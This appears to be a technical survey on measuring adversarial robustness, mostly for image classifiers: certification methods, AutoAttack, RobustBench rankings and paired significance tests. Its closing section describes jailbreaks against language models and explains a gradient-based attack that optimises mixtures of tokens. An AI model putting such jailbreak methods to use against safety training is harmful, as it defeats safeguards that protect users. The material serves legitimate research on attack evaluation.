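Faster verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain each logit but may be too wide. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, and takes about as long as running the network twice.

In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.04, interval arithmetic gives at least 0.08 for the linear part of the margin and at most 0.2 for the ReLU penalty. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.12, so IBP can't certify the picture, even though it is robust. The bound is loose because it uses a = 0.46 for one part and a = 0.54 for the other, and no picture has both values.

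Linear bounds preserve this connection by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Here the line is 0.25 × (a − 0.46), which gives a margin of at least −0.5a − b + 0.75. The lowest value of this expression within the budget is 0.04, so the picture is certified. The bound is exact with one unit, but in a deep network the slack from many such lines accumulates.

Both methods work best on networks trained to suit them. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small MNIST network with IBP and tried to certify it at ε = 0.3. IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, a linear method that usually gives tighter bounds, failed on 65.26%. A low certified accuracy may therefore result from a mismatch between the verifier and the network.

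### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any model, as Zhang and colleagues note, but only with a stated probability of being right. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the picture many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below this radius can alter the new classifier's answer:

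radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The verifier has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Covering all of them by smoothing would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, almost half of a pixel's full range, and few classifiers stay accurate on such noisy images. Smoothing is more useful for other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 75.7% on CIFAR-10 for L1 changes of up to 3.0, using uniform noise. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has an L1 norm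 of 96, so the 75.7% can't be compared with the L-infinity figures.

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and not to the network itself. An upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy has to come from an attack on that vote.

### An MNIST network with 64 undecided pictures

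The bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with a budget of 0.3 on an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification. The certified accuracy was 93.32%, and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 are known to be robust, 604 are known not to be, and 64 are undecided. AutoAttack's figure is therefore at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

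The uncertainty from the choice of test pictures is about as large. If these 10,000 pictures are a random sample of handwritten digits, a robust accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points.

The other attack results for this network were less accurate. Croce and Hein list a previously reported robust accuracy of 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high. The strongest of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 94.88%, and nearly all of the remaining drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack. An evaluator using only gradient-based attacks would have missed at least 92 vulnerable images.

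### Why the gap on CIFAR-10 looks so much wider

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the highest accuracies under attack are far above the highest certified accuracies. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tuned and retested the main training methods based on interval bounds, and the best reached 35.41% certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a different group, Lipschitz-based methods, as the clear leaders at this budget. These methods limit how fast the network's output can change.

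The 38 points between 73.71% and 35.41% don't measure the error of AutoAttack, because the two figures belong to different networks. The results from Mao and colleagues for a single seven-layer design give both bounds for the same network:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| IBP and PGD mixed | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
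| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| IBP and PGD mixed | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| PGD only | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |

For the networks trained with interval bounds, the gap at 8/255 is 0.61 points or less, about as narrow as on MNIST, so a better attack could barely lower their figures. Their figures are low mainly because training for certification makes a network less accurate. The mixed method's network misclassifies 46% of the unaltered pictures.

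The network trained only with PGD did about as well under attack as the mixed one and much better on clean pictures, but its certified accuracy is listed as "about 0%". That figure rests on ten pictures, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. This result is compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26% on the full test set. A failed proof also doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, so the network's true robust accuracy could be close to 35.93% or well below it.

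The same applies to the network with 73.71%. On many networks that can be certified, strong attacks come within about a point of the true robust accuracy, which is a reason to trust the figure. But certified training also changes how a network responds to attacks, so it is an assumption that attacks come as close on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

Some newer papers report both bounds for each network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) certifies networks with a fast verifier and uses accuracy under attack to show how much an exact verifier could add.

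### PGD compared with the exact answer

The error of an attack can be measured directly on networks small enough for exact verification. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four MNIST networks of one design, each trained on a provable bound for a different budget. The verifier settled every one of the 10,000 test pictures. The last column, calculated from their error rates, covers the pictures that the network classified correctly until something within the budget broke them:

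| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Breakable pictures that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 points at the smallest perturbation budget, but by 9.76 points at the largest. At the largest budget, it missed almost half of the images that could be successfully attacked, with a success rate of 17.7% compared with the true rate of 30.9%.

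PGD's estimate was closer on an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, at 90.97% compared with a true robust accuracy of 90.26%. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier ran out of time on a few images, but the results still show that PGD's estimate was 1.6 to 2.0 points too high at 2/255 and 0.8 to 1.1 points too high at 8/255.

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a picture if its nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. This is expected, because such pictures have few adversarial examples within reach. The large errors also come from networks trained on provable bounds. On the similar network from Zhang and colleagues, the gradient attacks missed pictures that Square Attack broke. AutoAttack didn't exist when Tjeng and colleagues ran their tests, and it might have come closer to the true robust accuracy.

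Later comparisons have pooled several attacks and measured distances instead of rates. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and kept the smallest successful change for each picture. That change was on average 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the true smallest change. In an older test, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), the Carlini and Wagner attack alone was often within 6.6% to 13% of the true smallest change.

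A small error in distance affects only the pictures near the edge of the budget. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4.65%, then at 8/255 it misses the pictures whose true distance is between about 7.64/255 and 8/255. In this region, the small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table of robustness curves lost about six points of accuracy for each extra 1/255 of budget, so the attack would overestimate the network's robust accuracy by about two points. The real error could be larger, because an average of 4.65% may include a few pictures for which the attacks were badly wrong. Nobody has made this comparison on networks the size of the current leaders, because exact verification is impractical for them.

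### Changes outside the budget

Even an exact robust accuracy covers only the changes that the budget allows. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can change a pixel value next to a sharp edge from 0 to 1. That is far more than the usual limit of 8/255, so a certificate for that limit does not cover the shifted picture.

A certificate for one norm only partly covers other norms. The L2 norm of a change is never smaller than its L-infinity norm, so an image certified against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 is also safe from L2 changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large.

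In principle, verifiers can also handle changes that aren't defined by a norm. Tjeng and colleagues point out that theirs can handle changes such as applying a filter to the picture, if linear constraints can describe the set of altered pictures. They consider it an open problem to define a set that contains the pictures people would find similar to the original.

### Altered pictures that people also misread

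A budget can also be too large. A change within 8/255 may make a picture of a horse look like something else, but the test still uses the original label.

Bartoldson and colleagues came across this problem while studying how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

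loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. With perfect training pictures, the fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the record network took somewhat more than 10²¹. The prediction therefore extrapolates over more than eight orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong.

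To test whether the limit came from the attack, three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the record network got wrong. The team members were right on about 64% and GPT-4 on 44%. Assuming the team members would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four people labeling it chose the correct label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

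This is useful evidence that the budget causes part of the measured failure, but how much is uncertain. Three classifiers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative group. They scored only about 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the originals too. Some of the 727 pictures were probably hard to recognise even before the attack.

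The corrected accuracy of 79.49% may be too high. The team removed invalid pictures only from among the network's failures and didn't check for them among the altered pictures it classified correctly. AutoAttack also returns only one adversarial example per picture, so even if that one is invalid, there may be another within the budget that people would still read correctly. A fairer test would have the attack search only among valid pictures, as Bartoldson and colleagues recommend, but that requires a measure of validity that a program can compute.

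## When can two defences be compared by their attack rates?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and the network with the higher upper bound is not always the more robust one. The order is certain only if one network's certified accuracy, which is a proved lower bound, is above the other's upper bound. The public leaderboard RobustBench has such a pair for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A small network trained for certification has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, and the network listed just below it has a robust accuracy of at most 29.35%. The small network is more robust on these images, although its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, against 92.80% for the other.

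Most pairs of defences have no such proof. Comparing them then assumes that the attack's estimate is about equally close to the true robust accuracy of each network, which is plausible only if the tests match and neither defence disrupts the attack.

### What has to match

Comparing two defences by their attack rates first requires that both were tested under the same threat model. *RobustBench* lists one training method with a robust accuracy of 65.87% under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 80.53% under an L2 budget of 0.5. The two networks share an architecture, and both were trained with additional images. A reader who overlooked the norms would mistake the change of test for a 15-point improvement. Even under a shared threat model, the comparison can be unfair if only one of the defences was built for it. *RobustBench* criticises an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under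 threat models other than the ones used in training, and with excessively large perturbations.

Small differences in the budget matter when results are close. Seven of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench use ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The small adversarially trained network discussed earlier lost about six points of accuracy per 1/255 near this budget, so the same change would raise its score by about 0.6 points. One of the seven entries scores 53.57% and ranks just above a network that scored 53.51% at 8/255. The smaller budget could easily account for that 0.06-point lead.

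Pixel scaling can cause much larger errors. If a program rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1 and still uses ε = 8/255, the attacker can change the original values by only 4/255. For the same small network, that would raise the measured robust accuracy from 8% to 32%. Image size causes a similar problem under the L2 norm, because the same change to every pixel has a larger norm in a larger image. Dong and colleagues corrected for this on ImageNet by dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of input values.

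The two evaluations must also use the same samples and the same definition of success. A mismatch in either can change a result by 20 points or more, as in the earlier examples.

An attack's success rate depends on the amount of computation until the attack has converged. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using twenty starts instead of one lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD by 2.8 points. Two identical copies of that network would therefore appear to differ by 2.8 points if one were attacked with twenty starts and the other with one. Equal computation is not always enough, because the attack may need more steps to converge on one defence than on the other. Running the attack on each network until it converges is safer.

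### Attacking each network or reusing the altered pictures

PGD follows the gradients of a particular network, so a white-box comparison needs a separate attack on each network. An evaluator can save computation by using one network, called the source, to make the altered pictures and then feeding them to all the others. This measures transfer, which is how often a change designed for the source also fools another network.

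Dong and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attack here is BIM, which is PGD without the random start:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked directly | Pictures made on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| ADP, a diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 12.2% | 71.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% |

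When tested on adversarial images transferred from another network, the undefended network looks as robust as the one trained with PGD. But an attacker with access to the weights can reduce the undefended network's accuracy to zero, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy stays at 48.3%.

The choice of source can even reverse the order. The first three rows used the TRADES network as the source. If an evaluator made the pictures on TRADES and then tested both TRADES and the undefended network on them, TRADES would score about 57% and the undefended network about 70%, because the attack was designed for TRADES. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using the PGD-trained network as the source for TRADES, so the last row comes from different pictures and is not strictly comparable with the others.

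Transfer results also vary between studies. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial images made using their other networks rarely fooled the two adversarially trained ones. *RobustBench* reports strong transfer from ordinary networks to robust ones and poor transfer in the opposite direction.

Transfer rates are appropriate if the attacker cannot access the target's weights under the threat model. Even then, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. In a white-box test, transferred adversarial images are a useful addition to the direct attack. For example, RobustBench lists a network by Kang and colleagues that adds a new block to an existing network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, 4.7 points higher than the original network's. Adding adversarial images made on the original network reduced this to 64.20%, 2.4 points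 below the original's best known figure.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

Dong, Fu and colleagues carried out one of the first broad comparisons of attacks and defences in 2019. Of their 15 attacks, five had white-box access, four relied on transfer, four used the network's output probabilities, and two used only its predicted label. They ran these on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, including one undefended network for each dataset. They left out PGD because its results are usually close to BIM's. For defences with useless or random gradients, they adapted the white-box attacks by substituting or averaging gradients.

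These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Dong and colleagues measured at 8/255. Convex is a network trained on a provable bound. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions. DeepFool searches for the smallest successful change, and NES estimates gradients from the output probabilities.

| Attack | TRADES | PGD training | Convex | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
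| FGSM | 60.9% | 56.0% | 36.6% | 29.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM | 56.8% | 48.3% | 34.3% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| DeepFool | 60.6% | 56.5% | 32.9% | 35.9% | 28.7% |
| NES | 66.7% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 79.7% | 12.1% |

ADP and PGD training tie under FGSM but differ by 36 points under BIM. RSE ranks last of the five defences under FGSM and first under NES. Dong and colleagues attribute its high score under NES to its random predictions, which make the estimated gradients unreliable.

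Many of these reversals disappear if we compare the networks by their lowest accuracy, which is the best available upper bound for each. Across all the untargeted L-infinity attacks in the study, including several not shown here, the lowest figures are 55.8% for TRADES, 48.3% for PGD training, 32.9% for Convex, 23.5% for RSE and 2.4% for ADP. An evaluator with the per-sample records could combine the attacks and lower these figures further.

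Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries. They describe a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps as more resistant than one that falls to zero after 10. Athalye and colleagues would call the two equally robust. The difference matters if each query costs the attacker money or risks detection, but much less if the attacker has white-box access and can run the extra steps in private.

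### When the curves cross

Even when attacks are combined, the ranking of two defences can reverse as the budget changes. In the same study, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD training at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). Both networks were trained for ε = 8/255. The reversal contradicts a claim that TRADES is more robust at every budget, but not a claim that it is more robust at 8/255.

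The ranking of RSE and Convex reverses within the usual budget. RSE has a clean accuracy of 86.1% and Convex 66.3%. Under BIM, the median smallest successful change is 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so RSE is still slightly ahead at about 4/255. At 8/255, Convex's accuracy is 10.8 points higher. A paper could therefore favour RSE by reporting only the median, or Convex by reporting only the accuracy at 8/255.

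When two curves cross, researchers who claim that one defence is better have to state the range of budgets over which it is. They should also choose the main budget before seeing the results, so they can't pick one that favours their own method. If every budget from zero to some maximum is equally likely, the expected accuracy is the area under the curve divided by that maximum. This gives one figure for each defence, but it depends on an assumption about attackers that is hard to check.

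### One attack for all, or the strongest attack on each?

A fixed attack such as AutoAttack is reproducible and takes no special skill to run. It also tests every network the same way, whereas the strength of a custom attack depends on who designed it and how long they worked on it. The *RobustBench* documentation describes adaptive evaluations as very useful but time-consuming, and "not standardized by definition". An earlier website, RobustML, ran no standard attack and relied on other researchers to submit evaluations. According to *RobustBench*, they submitted too few to give a full picture of recent defences.

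The main argument for using the strongest known attack is that robustness is defined by the worst allowed change, whichever method finds it. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings on existing defences, so these attacks may work badly on a new one. If a fixed attack works well against defence A but not defence B, using it on both tests B less severely.

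The strength of the best known attack on a network depends on how much researchers have tested that network. They have tried new attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues for years, and *RobustBench* found that the accuracies under the two strongest differed by only 0.03 points. A new defence may have been evaluated only once, by its designers, so its measured robust accuracy could still fall by several points while the older network's hardly changes.

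Fixed attacks and best known figures can therefore both make a new and unusual defence look more robust than it is. A fairer comparison runs the same standard attacks on both networks and has people outside the design team spend similar effort on an adaptive attack for each. It counts a sample as broken if any of these attacks succeeds on it. If one defence adds a component to the other, the evaluator should also test the new network on adversarial images made against the original one, as in the Kang example.

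### How RobustBench compares defences

*RobustBench* restricts which defences can enter, and its organisers run a standard attack, AutoAttack, on each network themselves. Entrants need a public paper and must share their trained weights with the organisers. If the weights are missing, the organisers can temporarily list the result as unverified.

The budgets are 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (L-infinity) for ImageNet. The ImageNet tests use 5,000 randomly chosen validation images, whose identifiers are published. Networks may resize or crop these images differently. The organisers treat this as a design choice but acknowledge that it makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable".

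The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. AutoAttack's gradient-based parts fail on these, and the organisers know of no standard way to run BPDA on them.
- Networks that use random numbers when classifying. Their answers can change between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy changes too, and averaging gradients does not always give a strong attack.
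- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

The organisers say that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak. The organisers accept that the restrictions could discourage some research and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

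AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, its gradient-free part, lowers accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network described earlier triggers this warning.

Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation to the leaderboard. It shows the AutoAttack result and the lowest known accuracy in separate columns, and ranks networks by the lowest known accuracy. The organisers say they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently did better on many networks with a similar amount of computation.

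### The leading results

In April 2026, these were the first five CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| Peng and colleagues, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
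| *Better Diffusion Models*, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

MeanSparse is a component added to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. In three cases, its apparent gain in robustness came from the attack used to measure it. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise the leading network's accuracy by 1.57 points, but under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which replaces the component's gradient, the network scores 0.61 points below the original. The gain also disappeared on the network by Peng and colleagues, where MeanSparse scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% with BPDA. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% with BPDA, compared with a best known figure of 42.66% for the original network.

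The choice of column has already affected later work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks, describes the leading network with MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives its accuracy as 75.28%, but that network is second by the best known figures.

Of the first 20 CIFAR-10 entries, only three have a best known figure more than one point below the AutoAttack result. All three add a component to an already trained network. Two use MeanSparse, and the third is the network by Kang and colleagues. For the other 17, the two figures differ by at most 0.37 points. This is encouraging, but equal figures may just mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. Some teams may also have overfitted to AutoAttack. Teams can reduce this risk by choosing the final version with other attacks and running AutoAttack once at the end.

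On ImageNet, *RobustBench* listed MIMIR first in May 2026, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy, followed by a network from Liu and colleagues with 59.56% and 78.92%. Both use Swin-L, a large transformer. Their results can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures, because the ImageNet budget is half as large and the task has 1,000 classes instead of ten.

According to Bunzel, the main CIFAR-10 list has no entries newer than 2024. The best networks submitted to it may therefore not be the best that exist.

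### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of the pictures a network could face. If n pictures give a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 14 points for 50 pictures, 3.1 points for 1,000 and 1.0 point for 10,000. The *RobustBench* tutorial shows how misleading 50 pictures can be. A network by Carmon and colleagues has 52% accuracy on 50 pictures against two of AutoAttack's four parts, but 59.53% on the full test set against all four, even though the full attack is stronger.

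When two defences face the same pictures, separate margins waste information. Many pictures are easy or hard for both networks, and these tell us nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the pictures on which the outcomes differ. Let b be the number that only defence A gets wrong, and c the number that only defence B gets wrong. Mistakes on unaltered pictures count too, so that the result matches robust accuracy. The test statistic is:

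z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose that out of 10,000 shared pictures, 300 are broken only under defence A and 200 only under B. B's robust accuracy is then one percentage point higher. If the defences were equally robust, each of these 500 pictures would be equally likely to be broken only under A or only under B, like a coin toss. We would expect 250 of each, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed 300 is about 4.5 standard deviations above that (z ≈ 4.5), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points.

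An unpaired test would not detect this difference. If both accuracies are near 50%, its standard error for the difference is 0.71 points, so z is only 1.4. With a tenth as many pictures and the same proportions, the counts would be 30 and 20, and even the paired test would give a z of 1.4.

Two published percentages give b − c but not b + c, the number of pictures on which the two defences' outcomes differ. The scores of the first two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench differ by 61 pictures, which is significant at the 95% level only if their outcomes differ on fewer than about 970 pictures. The scores of the first two ImageNet entries differ by six pictures out of 5,000. That would be significant only if their outcomes differed on almost no other pictures, so we can't say which one is more robust.

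Significance tests such as McNemar's account only for chance in the choice of pictures. If an attack misses 300 adversarial examples on one network because of masked gradients, the difference between the networks may be highly significant under McNemar's test even though a better attack would remove it.

### Restarts, software and training runs

Attacks with random starts can give different results each time. *RobustBench* measured this variation by running AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks. The standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points, or fewer than two images in the CIFAR-10 test set, so the variation is negligible for AutoAttack on networks of this kind. PGD with a single start may vary more.

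Software can matter more than the random seed. The same researchers found that using different versions of PyTorch and torchvision changed an ImageNet network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 pictures, which is more than the 0.12-point difference in robust accuracy between the first two ImageNet entries.

Training is random too, because the starting weights and the order of the pictures vary. Training a network again by the same method will change its robust accuracy. McNemar's test compares two particular networks, so showing that one training method is better requires several networks trained by each method.

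Suppose three runs of method A give 50.1%, 50.9% and 51.4%, and three runs of method B give 51.0%, 51.6% and 52.8%. The means differ by one point. If s is the standard deviation between runs and k the number of runs per method, the standard error of this difference is:

√(s_A²/k + s_B²/k)

In this invented example the standard error is 0.65 points, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. With only three runs of each method, the difference would have to be more than about 2.8 standard errors to be significant. A paired test on one network from each method might still find a very significant difference. That result could be correct for those two networks, but it wouldn't show that method B usually gives better results.

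### Training data and network size

A leaderboard entry combines a training method with a dataset and a network design, and all three affect the score. The CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench include a few pairs that differ mainly in one of them:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size: ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, same method, 100 million generated pictures | 58.50% | 66.10% |
| Data: WideResNet-70-16 without and with extra pictures, same paper | 57.14% | 65.87% |
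| Method: WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues to the best later entry with no extra or generated pictures listed | 44.04% | 58.04% |

Better training methods raised accuracy by 14 points on one network design. But changing the network's size or training data can raise it by eight or nine points, which is more than the difference between most recent methods. A new method tested on a larger network with more data may therefore score higher than an older one even if the method itself is no better.

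The leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't fully solve this problem. It marks the leading network as having no extra data, although the network trained on 300 million generated images, according to a note below the title. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) likewise links CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and strong ImageNet results to larger networks.

Network size also affects robust accuracy on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that works across network designs. Their ConvNeXt networks on the *RobustBench* list have robust accuracies of 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%, from smallest to largest.

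To show that a training method is better than an older one, researchers need to retrain a network with the older method, using the same network design, data and amount of training. If the goal is only to choose a network to use, differences in data and size don't matter, but the compute needed to run each network does.

### A model results table

The table below gives an example comparison, with invented figures for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The networks have the same design and training data. The budget is 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale unless a row lists a different one, and "all attacks" means the worst case per sample over PGD, AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on each defence.

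| | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ten starts | 0.0% | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 51.2% | 51.9% |
| All attacks | 0.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| ASR, all attacks | 100% | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| All attacks at 4/255 | 0.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| All attacks at 12/255 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 32.1% |
| Pictures that only this defence gets wrong | – | 300 | 200 |
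| AutoAttack, mean of five training runs (standard deviation) | – | 51.1% (0.4) | 51.8% (0.3) |

These results support the claim that B is about one point more robust than A at 8/255. McNemar's z is 4.5, and the training runs differ by 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.22. They don't support the claim that B is better at every budget, because A leads at 4/255 and on clean pictures.

The undefended column shows how much each defence lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the L-infinity leaderboard had a mean clean accuracy of 87.5%. This was 12.0 points below the best undefended network, but 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a related design. The measured drop therefore depends on the baseline, and training an undefended network of the same design gives the most direct comparison.

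A reader also needs the following details to check or repeat the comparison:

- the norm, the pixel scale, any resizing or cropping, and what the attacker knows;
- the identifiers of the test pictures, and whether errors before the attack count as failures;
- every attack setting, including the loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and stopping rule, with evidence that the attack converged;
- how the adaptive attacks work, who designed them and how much effort went into each defence;
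- the number of weights, all real and generated training pictures, and the computation used for training;
- how the team chose the final version of each network, and which attacks and pictures it used to do so;
- the software versions and random seeds;
- the trained weights, the altered pictures and the result for every sample.

With the per-sample results, another researcher can run a paired test or add a new attack to the worst-case calculation without rerunning the old ones.

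## How do success rates carry over to language models?

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of requests in a test set for which the attack gets a harmful answer. This is similar to the ASR for image classifiers, but it also depends on how many answers the attacker may sample and who decides whether an answer is harmful.

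### Text has no natural ε

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but can only replace a token with another token. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes nearly every token and preserves its meaning. Limiting the number of changed tokens therefore doesn't keep the correct answer the same, whereas limiting pixel changes to 8/255 usually does for a photograph. A jailbreak attacker also writes the whole input and has no reason to keep it close to an original. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,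 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreak threat models set no limit on the distance between inputs and only require the input to be text.

Without a budget ε to plot robustness against, researchers can plot an attack's success rate against the attacker's effort, measured in queries or computation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at the same effort or the same success rate. It found that most papers report only one level of effort, usually the one with the highest success rate.

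### PGD on mixtures of tokens

PGD needs an input that it can change gradually. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) creates one by allowing mixtures of tokens. A token normally corresponds to a row of zeros with a single 1 at its position in the vocabulary. In a mixture, the row can hold any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so it can process a mixture as a weighted average of embeddings.

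Each gradient step changes the weights, and a projection then returns them to the nearest valid mixture. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a step leaves the weights at 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. The projection subtracts the same amount from each weight and sets any negative results to zero. The amount is whatever makes the final weights add up to 1, in this case 0.15, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Unlike the projection for images, this one doesn't keep the input close to an original.

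The attack converts a mixture of tokens to text by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position, and the text can fail even if the mixture succeeded. Suppose an attack succeeds if its score is above 0.5, and a mixture of two tokens with weights w and 1 − w scores 4w(1 − w). At w = 0.6 the score is 0.96, but keeping only the first token sets w to 1 and the score to zero. Geisler and colleagues reduce the conversion error with a second projection that favours mixtures dominated by a few tokens. They also compute the loss on the converted text at every step and keep the best text found. They still observe that effective text seems much harder to find than effective mixtures. An ASR for text attacks should therefore count only attacks that succeed with the converted text.

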